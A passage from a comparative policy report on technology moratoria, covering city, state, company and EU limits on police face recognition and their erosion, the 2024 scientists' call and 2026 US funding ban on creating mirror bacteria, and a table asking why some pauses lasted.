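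Face surveillance is not necessarily permanent, even though faces are, because identifying a stranger requires a matching photograph and databases can be deleted. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion users. It kept their photographs, though, and its parent company began testing face recognition again in 2024 to detect fraudulent advertisements. The theft of a template is harder to reverse, because the victim cannot change their face like a password and nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

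Judith Donath, a scholar of online society, thought it better to prohibit particular harms than a particular technology. The security expert Bruce Schneier made a related objection in *Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Enough* (2020), calling the bans well intentioned but too narrow because companies and governments can also identify people by their phones, walk or number plates. Hartzog and Selinger accepted Donath's approach for almost every other digital technology but wanted a ban on facial recognition in addition to general rules.

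In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog later added that even harmless uses do damage, because they accustom people to the technology. If so, every traveller who passes through a face-scanning gate makes a future ban less likely. This claim is hard to test, since familiarity might also help people learn what to fear.

### Racial errors and wrongful arrests

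Most campaigners gave race at least as much weight. In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019) shared Hartzog and Selinger's concerns but focused mainly on race, calling the technology "racializing" and saying it needed controls like those on nuclear waste.

In December 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, published tests of nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) gives the result that campaigners cite most, which is that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. The NYPD amended its policy in November 2023 to reflect what it called major improvements in accuracy.

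A month after the NIST report, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family for stealing watches. Software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurred still of the thief. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed suits over two more wrongful arrests, in Maryland and Florida.

The argument from error and the argument from entrenchment lead to different policies. If the problem is that the software makes mistakes, a moratorium until it improves makes sense, but the case for one weakens as the error rate falls. Hartzog and Selinger's entrenchment argument gets stronger as the software improves, because a system that never made a mistake could follow everyone. Campaigners used both arguments at once, which helped them win support but made some of their bans easier to challenge when police could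 point to better software.

### What cities and states won

San Francisco's supervisors voted for the first city ban on facial recognition on 14 May 2019. VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019) quotes their finding that the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that the technology would "exacerbate racial injustice". Catherine Stefani, the only supervisor to vote against the ban, thought her questions about public safety remained unanswered. In the ordinance, the supervisors also noted that governments had used surveillance to intimidate some communities more than others. They justified the ban mainly by citing abuse and discrimination, with less emphasis on permanence.

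Oakland, Boston and other cities followed. Portland, Oregon, passed the broadest ban in September 2020, which also barred private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reports that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, the first time it had lobbied there, and that banks, hotels and retailers asked for exemptions.

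| Place | Restriction | Reason given | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban on use by city departments, 2019 | Threat to civil rights, racial injustice | Still in the city's code in 2024 |
| California | Three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras, from January 2020 | Like making everyone show identification at all times | Expired on 1 January 2023 |
| New Orleans | Ban on police use, December 2020 | Police had concealed their use | Partly reversed in July 2022, as killings rose |
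| Virginia | Ban on use by local police without legislators' approval, July 2021 | Detectives had used it without public knowledge | Replaced by rules in July 2022, as crime rose |

New Orleans banned face recognition after its police admitted hiding their use of it from the council for years, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022), which campaigned to keep the ban. Less than two years later, the council voted 4 to 2 to reverse part of it. Insurance Journal (2022) notes that the council had passed the ban when crime was low, and that killings had since risen to levels last seen in the years after Hurricane Katrina. Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022) reports that under the new ordinance, police must get a judge's approval and may use the software only to investigate 39 types of violent crime.

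In a Reuters report, *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, Dave (2022) attributes the nationwide retreat from bans to crime and lobbying by developers. Virginia's new law required police to use software that had scored at least 98 per cent in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups. This requirement addresses the complaint about racial errors but not the one about entrenchment. Vermont kept its ban, then the strictest of any state, but added an exception in 2021 for investigating child sex crimes.

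California's moratorium expired because its supporters needed a new majority to extend it and did not get one. It had stopped some use of face recognition, since San Diego suspended an existing programme just before the moratorium took effect. San Francisco's ban stays in force unless the police can win a new majority to repeal it. City voters relaxed other surveillance rules in March 2024, giving police a year to use new tools before asking for approval, but the San Francisco Administrative Code, as amended, still makes it unlawful for departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition. The end date in California therefore put the moratorium's supporters at a disadvantage, regardless of what anyone had learned while it was in force.

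Restrictions have also continued to appear. In February 2026 Milwaukee's police announced a moratorium on all use of face recognition, the day after a public meeting at which every member of the public who spoke opposed the technology. *The correct call* (Brower, 2026), a statement by a city alderman, quotes the email in which the department cited public concern "in light of national circumstances". The department still thought the technology was useful.

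### The company pauses of 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on their face recognition businesses in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said on 8 June that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. The commentary *Defund Facial Recognition* quotes IBM's opposition to using the technology "for mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms". On 10 June Amazon paused police use of its software for a year to give Congress time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and Amazon extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell face recognition to American police until a national law governed it.

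None of the three companies gave permanence as its reason, and at least two gave up little. Microsoft had no contracts for face recognition with local police in the United States, and IBM was a minor supplier. The specialist companies that police relied on kept selling, including Clearview AI, which has copied billions of photographs from the internet into a searchable database. Even a long halt by Amazon and Microsoft would not count as durable in the sense used here, because most suppliers never joined it.

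IBM's promise was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that would match faces for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that this was not mass surveillance, so it did not break the promise.

### Europe's abandoned moratorium and the AI Act

In January 2020, journalists obtained a European Commission draft that described a possible three-to-five-year ban on companies and governments using face recognition in public places. Officials would have used the time to work out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. This was the closest any large government came to a moratorium based on option value. But the Commission warned in the draft that a ban might hold back the technology, and preferred to enforce existing data-protection law. It dropped the idea from the final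 paper, published in February, and called for a public debate instead.

The EU's AI Act is narrower. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of crimes on a fixed list of serious offences. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and must request approval within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed their own law allowing them.

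The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its database. It does not ban searching recorded footage for a suspect, though it classes such systems as high-risk. Police who cannot scan a crowd live may still be able to identify the people in it afterwards. For someone deciding whether to attend a protest, a search the next day may be as worrying as a live one.

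### Searches through other agencies

A city can forbid its own police to run facial recognition searches, but another agency may be free to run them on their behalf. The Markup examined 17 local bans in 2021 and found that officials in six of the cities believed their police could still use results from elsewhere. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts software that another government body operates. Council member Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest, saying, "This does not stop facial recognition."

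The San Francisco Police Department added a disclosure about face recognition requests to its annual surveillance report (2023) and has published a log (2024). In May 2020, a year after the city's ban, an officer investigating a violent robbery sent stills of the suspect to a regional intelligence centre and asked for a face search. The Markup describes another case, in which police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun, and a regional centre outside the city's jurisdiction used face recognition and sent back a name. The police said officers had already recognised him. 48 Hills (2025) reports that the non-profit Secure Justice sued the city in 2024, alleging among other things that police had outsourced searches to evade the ban.

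Milwaukee's police had no face recognition system of their own before the 2026 moratorium. But the ACLU of Wisconsin says they admitted using other agencies' systems for at least two or three years without a written policy.

Something similar happened in New York, which restricts face searches but does not ban them. Police there normally search only arrest and parole photographs. According to the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants, the fire department used Clearview and driving-licence records to identify a protester for the police. A court recognised that the police were relying on firefighters to do "what the NYPD could not".

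EPIC's *Project Dystopia* describes a network of more than 200 face recognition cameras in New Orleans run by a non-profit, Project NOLA, which sent police live alerts about people on its lists. The city's 2022 ordinance allowed face recognition searches only in specific violent cases. The police department suspended the alerts in 2025.

These cases show that leakage occurs but not how often. The known San Francisco requests are few, and a detective who has to ask a favour for each search will probably run fewer. The bans seem to have reduced police use without ending it.

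### Use in 2026

Nobody keeps a complete count of the American police departments that use face recognition, but federal use is growing. Mills cites a May 2026 Congressional Research Service report that found that deployment was accelerating and that no comprehensive rules governed it. Customs and Border Protection is extending face scans to all non-citizens who cross the border by air, land or sea.

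Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also use the technology inside the country, with a phone app called Mobile Fortify that can scan a person's face in the street (Office of Sen. Edward J. Markey, *Markey, Wyden, and Merkley Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App*, 2025). Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that immigration agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. EPIC (2026) says ICE does not let people refuse a scan and keeps the data for 15 years.

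British police have gone further with live scanning. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned about three million faces and raised ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. In January 2026 the government said it would increase the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales from ten to fifty. Police there also run about 25,000 searches a month against stored custody photographs.

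Britain's one court-imposed halt came in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policies and later resumed using the technology, so this too was a converted pause.

### The federal moratorium bill

Democrats in Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), the bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using systems that identify people by face, voice or gait. States and cities would have to adopt similar limits to receive certain federal grants. The bill would also bar courts from admitting evidence gathered in violation of the law and let people sue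 if an agency used their data unlawfully.

Although the bill is called a moratorium, it is a ban, because only a new act of Congress could lift it. The first version was also a ban. Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) reports that it had no time limit. Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium* reports that it failed. Later versions also failed, and the current one will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

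The sponsors' reasons have shifted. IAPP's *US lawmakers reintroduce bill on biometric surveillance moratorium* quotes Senator Edward Markey in 2021 on the need to stop the technology "becoming irreversibly imbedded in our society". In 2026 Markey called the technology one of the "tools of authoritarianism", and other sponsors spoke of immigrants, protesters and wrongful arrests. They said that people of colour could be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. That figure matches the worst end of NIST's 2019 range and is a poor guide to the best current software.

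In February, Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office announced a narrower bill that would bar ICE and CBP from using the technology and make them delete the data they had collected (*Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). This deals more directly with entrenchment, because a ban that left the databases in place would be much easier for a later government to reverse.

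### The police case for use under rules

Police argue that face recognition gives them leads they would not otherwise have, and that rules can prevent its abuse. Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) quotes an NYPD spokesperson who called it an "important tool" and said officers would never make an arrest on a match alone. New York officers need senior approval to search beyond the usual photographs, and can face penalties for misuse. CBS 58's *Milwaukee police ban facial recognition technology after community pushback* quotes a critic in law enforcement who called a total ban "kind of shortsighted".

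TMJ4's *MKE police chief outlines facial recognition limits as residents voice concerns* (2026) reports that independent experts at New York University's Policing Project told Milwaukee that communities should allow facial recognition, if at all, only with strong safeguards. London's record suggests that police can scan large crowds with very few false alerts when they set a strict threshold for matches.

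Opponents reply that the rules fail in practice, and the New York and New Orleans cases support this claim. The rule against arresting on a match alone is also weaker than it sounds. When software wrongly picks out an innocent person, it does so because that person looks like the culprit, so a witness who is then shown a photo line-up is likely to choose the same person. The witness's choice is therefore not independent evidence. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face match followed by such a line-up.

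It is also hard to show that the technology reduces crime. When New Orleans reversed its ban, the ACLU of Louisiana said there was "absolutely no evidence" that it would reduce violence. That is a fair point about overall crime rates, but a detective only needs to show that a match helped solve a case, and some matches clearly have. Better accuracy will not settle the disagreement, which is about whether those cases justify a system that can also identify everyone at a demonstration.

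### Can a city remove its cameras?

Hartzog and Selinger predicted that people would be "stuck with" surveillance once governments had built it. The best recent tests of this prediction involve automated licence-plate readers, which raise many of the same concerns as face surveillance because they record where people go and let police search the records.

San Diego has switched off a camera network twice, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article republished by an immigrant-rights group that opposed the cameras. About ten years ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras to monitor traffic and parking. Police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using them to investigate crimes. Hartzog and Selinger had described this kind of drift from one purpose to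 another. After protests over privacy, the whole system was off by late summer 2020.

San Diego then installed a new network, with 500 cameras and plate readers from the company Flock. On 16 November 2026 the council voted 7 to 0 to end police use of the readers. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off such a network. Police lost access within a day, except for two administrators, and the supplier agreed to remove the hardware for free. The city is having the data erased, except for what police had already saved as evidence.

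NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that three members who had voted for the license plate readers in 2025 changed their minds. Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support in October. Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert turned against the readers later, after learning that police had used them to track an officer under internal investigation and a domestic-violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The department said its policy allowed this. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) also mentions wider worries about privacy and abuse, and residents feared that federal immigration agents would use the data. An ordinance requires the council to review each surveillance technology every year, which gave opponents a regular chance to force a vote. At the same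 meeting, the council renewed its approval for dozens of other surveillance tools.

Fresno faced a similar campaign and decided differently. On 3 December 2026 its council voted unanimously to replace Flock's readers with 88 made by Axon, another police supplier. Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*, reports that the readers were part of a five-year, $26.6 million agreement that also covered software for handling calls to the police. The council must approve rules for the readers before police turn them on. Council member Mike Karbassi did not want to take away a tool that police had long relied on in investigations, especially of violent crime. This is entrenchment, since past use had become a reason to continue. The readers will also be harder to remove later because the agreement ties them to other services the police want.

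The strong form of the entrenchment claim is wrong, because a large city can remove cameras its police rely on. But removal may not last either, since San Diego bought a second system after abandoning the first. In Fresno, the technology remained after residents got rid of a company.

Face databases are probably harder to remove than cameras. In 2012 the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police had acted unlawfully in keeping custody photographs of people who were never convicted. In 2023 the official who oversaw police biometrics said forces still held an estimated three million such photographs.

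## Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, a group of scientists asked the world not to create mirror bacteria, which would be microbes built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. They based their argument mainly on the fear that nobody could stop such a microbe from spreading if it escaped. Mirror bacteria do not exist, whereas police already used the face surveillance systems that campaigners wanted cities to give up. In July 2026, the US government barred federal funding for creating mirror bacteria.

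### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you cannot turn one to match the other. Living things almost always use only one form of each molecule. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars.

Much of biology depends on molecules fitting together, and a mirror-image molecule often doesn't fit, like a left glove on a right hand. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and short stretches of DNA. Drug companies are interested in these molecules because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system reacts to them weakly.

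The same properties would be dangerous in something that multiplies. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not either. Many antibiotics might also fail. *Mirror Life*, a brief for policymakers by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

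Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

### The warning of December 2024

Scientists writing in *Science* pointed out the danger in 1992, but for the next three decades funders mostly treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) lists some of the grants. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders supported related work. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects.

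The 2024 warning also appeared in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists, two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first. Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had worked towards mirror cells, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the practical uses that drew researchers to the field "are the reasons we're terrified of it now".

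The group called for a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, and asked funders to state publicly that they would not pay for it. It also wanted to prevent the production of certain precursors, and suggested considering new laws and monitoring sales of some materials.

It recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicine or research, and supported continuing most work on building ordinary cells. It also proposed open, international research on defences, without making mirror bacteria or their key precursors.

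Adamala and colleagues' request is a moratorium in the sense used here, though they do not use the word, because it has a condition for ending. They would change their minds if "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. This leaves the burden of proof with anyone who wants to go ahead.

### Why containment would not be enough

In the 1970s, NIH allowed recombinant DNA research to proceed in bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Adamala and colleagues rejected that solution for mirror bacteria. They argue that evolution or human error could defeat the safeguards, and that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, someone could make another without the safeguards. New drugs or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across all the world's ecosystems. Even a mirror bacterium that infected few species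 could therefore do "unprecedented and irreversible harm".

This argument is about irreversible knowledge as well as irreversible biological effects, because others would learn from a first success that mirror bacteria can be made. A pause on mirror bacteria therefore has to prevent the experiment itself, unlike the pause on heritable genome editing.

Such a pause can still have option value, because scientists can learn some things without creating the organism, for example by testing how immune cells respond to harmless mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has drawn up a list of questions that can be studied this way, backed by grants. Its first computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

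The evidence that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is less certain. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, points out in *Nature* that the sugar chains on cells vary more in handedness than proteins do. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune reaction than mirror proteins alone. Experiments could test this, and a strong reaction would weaken the case for the pause. But tests on separate molecules cannot fully show how a living organism would behave in the wild, so the pause's supporters and opponents may never agree that the condition for lifting it has been met.

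### From a scientists' promise to a funding ban

Scientists who had been interested in making mirror cells were among the first to accept the warning against it. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, which reposts a news report, cites Adamala as saying that virtually all of them had agreed not to. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, likewise knows of no group still working on a mirror cell. As with Cohen and Boyer in 1974, the promise was credible because some of the people making it were giving up their own plans.

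Scientists and ethicists then met several times to discuss what should follow. In February 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life. Slides by members of the group behind the 2024 warning, posted by the National Academies, quote a *Science* report that nobody at the conference argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. Nearly 100 people met in Paris that June, and many thought self-regulation would not be enough. Meetings followed in Manchester and Washington that autumn.

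| Body | Position | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary | Do not create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk | Voluntary |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium | Advice to governments |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Agree on red lines, perhaps through a global forum, well before mirror life is feasible | Advice to governments |
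| Several American research funders | No money for research aimed at creating mirror life | Condition on their grants |
| UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder | Mirror biology listed as a topic with potential for misuse | Guidance to researchers |
| US government, July 2026 | No federal money for creating mirror organisms | Condition on federal funding |

UNESCO's committee went further than the Asilomar signatories, according to Ireland, but it cannot bind governments. In February 2026, Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was disappointed that no major scientific body had yet imposed a moratorium. He thought a rule against research leading directly to mirror life should be "completely uncontroversial".

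These meetings are weaker evidence of independent agreement than their number suggests. People who wrote the 2024 warning helped plan several of them, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American laboratory that employs one of the writers. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which some of the writers now convene discussions, requested the National Academies' workshop and helped pay for another in Washington. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that recent efforts to raise the alarm have been associated with philanthropies concerned with existential risk. The philanthropies' involvement doesn't make the warning wrong, and mainstream public funders had paid for the early research on the other side.

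The American ban is part of the wider policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. The U.S. Government added mirror organisms in a footnote to the first outcome the policy prohibits, which is making a biological agent more harmful. The classification is slightly odd, since a mirror bacterium would be a new organism rather than an enhanced existing one, but the footnote leaves little doubt that officials meant to ban mirror organisms.

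The clause names only organisms, so scientists can presumably still get federal money for mirror drugs. Very little current chemistry comes close enough to a living cell to need the policy's outside review. Like the rest of the policy, the clause does not stop privately funded work. Huxiu reports that no government had passed a law against creating mirror life when the policy appeared.

### How speculative the danger is

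Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria pose much of a threat. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, said that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or competitive outside very controlled conditions. Another expert in the article did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making a mirror organism. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects a mirror bacterium to compete badly with ordinary bacteria and survive poorly.

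John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who signed the warning, replies that many of his co-authors had expected the same thing, because natural food would have the wrong handedness. They changed their minds after concluding that the environment contains enough nutrients a mirror bacterium could use. Both sides are reasoning from the behaviour of ordinary bacteria and isolated molecules, and neither has observed a mirror bacterium.

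Thin evidence can justify a pause when the early gain is small and the possible loss is very large, even if the warning is probably wrong. In the worked example at the start of this report, the early gain was 10 and the loss was 40, so waiting was justified only if the chance of the bad outcome was above one in four. With an early gain of 1 and a loss of 4,000, which are also invented numbers, a chance above one in 4,000 would be enough.

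Zhu objects that if such a distant danger justified a moratorium on basic research, so would many other dangers in biotechnology, physics and computer science. That would follow if the size of the imagined disaster were all that mattered. But the benefits of developing a technology sooner also matter, and for most technologies with frightening possibilities, delaying those benefits would be a significant loss.

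### Whether a ban is premature

Ellington compares the proposal to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". Zhu similarly argues that it would have been wrong to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity. These comparisons are good arguments against banning all mirror chemistry, but weaker ones against banning one organism. A ban on transistors would have prevented computers, whereas chemists could still make most of the useful molecules under the 2024 proposal.

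Zhu accepts that nobody should create dangerous organisms and proposes adapting the rules as knowledge accumulates. The checkpoint would be the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act after that and would know more about what to forbid.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reply in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that there are few reliable warning signs, and that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. They want governments to start work on laws and treaties at once because these take years. The regulation of ocean fertilisation supports their argument, since the binding amendment that governments adopted in 2013 was still not in force eleven years later. Zhu's checkpoint would be useful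 for reviewing existing rules, but waiting until then to start writing them would be risky.

### The effect on useful chemistry

Drug developers are working on dozens of mirror molecules as possible treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases. Zhu suggests that mirror molecules could also serve as calorie-free sugars, long-lasting data storage and enzymes that break down plastic waste. The signatories of the 2024 warning do not want to stop any of this, and Glass says they see "absolutely no reason to prohibit" mirror peptides (short chains of amino acids).

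The dispute is sharper over tools that might serve both purposes. Zhu's group has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, a version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, because it could greatly speed up the search for drugs. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept one that was never put into a cell. Adamala thinks pursuing mirror life is not worth the risk, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

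Zhu has some reason to fear that the restrictions will grow. The 2024 article recommended controls on certain precursors. In the later slides, members of the group say that research aimed at "key enabling technologies" should not be funded or conducted either. Drug researchers might want some of those technologies. At the Geneva debate, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a foundation that brings scientists and diplomats together, argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks. A rule against creating the organism is narrow enough to meet most of Zhu's objection, but it would not settle the argument over the ribosome.

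### What the pause costs

Nobody sells mirror bacteria or depends on them, so a ban would not deprive companies of revenue, patients of a treatment or armies of a weapon. The only people who would lose something are a few scientists who found the problem interesting and anyone who might have benefited from later uses. For instance, mirror bacteria might have made drugs in industrial tanks without the viral infections that can ruin a batch, but Adamala and colleagues argue that chemists can make the same molecules in other ways.

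In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) describe mirror bacteria as a rare opportunity to prevent a global threat from emerging. At the Geneva debate, Adam Day of the United Nations University said that governments often regulate a technology seriously only after markets have come to depend on it. Acting earlier is normally a guess because a technology's harms are hard to predict before it is widely used, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. With mirror bacteria, however, scientists could identify a specific danger from theory and from experiments on molecules.

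The pause might lead funders to avoid legitimate mirror chemistry for fear of controversy, and governments would have to pay for any monitoring. Both drawbacks will probably grow as the chemistry becomes more useful.

Leakage would also matter more here than for almost any other technology, because a release anywhere could harm everyone. Kalra and colleagues think some people might still create mirror life because they reject the warning, believe they can control the risk or want a weapon. Such a weapon would have little military value because it could infect the attacker's own people and crops, but a government that believed it could control the organism might still want one. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to share research and risk assessments with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. The new American policy makes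 that cooperation harder, because it also bars federal funding for life-science research in China.

### Why two years of restraint prove little

The pause is only two years old, so it cannot yet count as durable. Even in December 2029 its record would be hard to interpret, because nobody can yet make mirror bacteria. Sterile seeds raised a similar problem, though a company at least held a patent on a method.

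If the forecasts are right, nobody could break the pause before the mid-2030s. By then the scientists who gave up the goal in 2024 may have retired, and the work may be cheap enough for people who never took part in their discussions. Officials must review the American policy by July 2030, so a later administration could drop the clause before it stops any experiment. Many countries banned heritable genome editing when nobody could edit an embryo accurately, and companies began looking for ways around those bans only after the tools improved.

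## What separates the pauses that lasted from those that did not

Three of the nine technologies in this table have lasting pauses: sterile seeds, ocean fertilisation and heritable genome editing. Irreversibility was not clearly the main argument for pausing any of them.

| Technology | Irreversibility claimed | Main argument? | Form of pause | Duration | Leakage | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
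| Recombinant DNA | Biological | No | Scientists' promise, 1974 | 7 months | None known at the time; Soviet weapons work later | Converted to NIH rules |
| Sterile seeds | Entrenchment | Partly | UN decision, 2000; some national laws | 26 years | None known | In force |
| Ocean fertilisation | Biological | No | UN decision, 2008 | 18 years | Two known releases | In force |
| Gene drives | Biological | Yes | None; UN conditions on release, 2018 | – | – | Still in laboratories |
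| Gain-of-function research | Biological; knowledge | At first | Scientists' promise, 2012; US funding pauses, 2014 and 2025 | 1 year; 3 years; since May 2025 | Private and foreign laboratories | First two converted; third giving way to a funding ban |
| Autonomous weapons | Entrenchment; knowledge | Only for urgency | None | – | – | Talks due to run until 2028 |
| Heritable genome editing | Biological | No | Scientists' appeals from 2015; national laws | 11 years | Three births in China | In force |
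| Face surveillance | Entrenchment | Partly | City bans; state and company moratoria | 1 to 7 years | Searches through other agencies | Some loosened or expired; use growing |
| Mirror bacteria | Biological; knowledge | Yes | Scientists' promise, 2024; US funding ban, 2026 | 2 years | None known | In force, but nobody can yet do the work |

### The kind of irreversibility claimed

The kind of irreversibility did not decide which pauses lasted, since technologies with the same kind fared differently. Campaigners claimed biological irreversibility for both heritable editing and gene drives, but only heritable editing has a durable pause. They claimed entrenchment for both sterile seeds and autonomous weapons, but only sterile seeds have one. Irreversible knowledge never appears alone in the table. Only the pause on mirror bacteria covers the experiment that would create the knowledge, and nobody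 has yet been able to break that pause.

Campaigners who relied more heavily on the irreversibility argument did no better. It was the main argument against gene drives, which so far face no moratorium; against mirror bacteria, where the pause is too recent to judge; and, at first, against gain-of-function research, where two pauses ended in reviews. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because people tend to warn of permanent harm before anyone has been hurt, when governments are slow to act whatever the argument.

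### Who could break the pause

A pause should be easier to keep when few people can break it. The recombinant DNA pause fits this explanation best, since the field was small and the inventors of the practical method were among those who asked for the pause. Heritable genome editing counts against the explanation, because thousands of fertility clinics handle human embryos, yet as far as anyone knows only He Jiankui's team has broken the pause.

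A chokepoint can help a pause hold even when many people could break it. Heritable editing supports this explanation best, because anyone who edits an embryo needs a clinic to transfer it. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an example from another field: a 2006 American law held back the country's online gambling market by stopping banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling itself. Ocean fertilisation counts against the explanation, because it takes only a ship and some iron, yet most people have observed that pause. Whoever controls a chokepoint can also reopen it, as the US government did in 2017 when it lifted its pause on funding virus experiments. Chokepoints therefore explain compliance with a pause better than they explain its duration.

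Of the cases in the table, only autonomous weapons involve open military rivalry, and they have no pause, so the table is a weak test of this explanation. Two cases outside the table, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the moratoria on nuclear testing, count against the idea that rivals never hold back. Herzog and Parson noted in 2016 that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a test moratorium, though no treaty required it. Foreign seismographs record nuclear explosions, so each state could check on the others, but nobody can check the software in a drone that way.

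Scholars disagree about whether the ban on blinding lasers is a good model for regulating autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2015) presented it as a possible model. But IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, which summarizes work by the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, argues that autonomous weapons, unlike other weapons, cannot be banned as a category. Rosert and Sauer would instead require human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. Their view fits the history better, since negotiators in 1995 could define a blinding laser by its purpose.

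### What people would have to give up

Low demand is a good explanation for why the pause on sterile seeds lasted, since the companies that might have sold them had other ways to protect their sales. Sandberg also attributes the worldwide restraint on human cloning to low demand. Face surveillance, by contrast, was in demand. Police already used it, and several legislatures loosened their bans when crime rose.

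Gene drives, which few companies hoped to sell, count against this explanation unless demand includes the governments that wanted them for malaria control.

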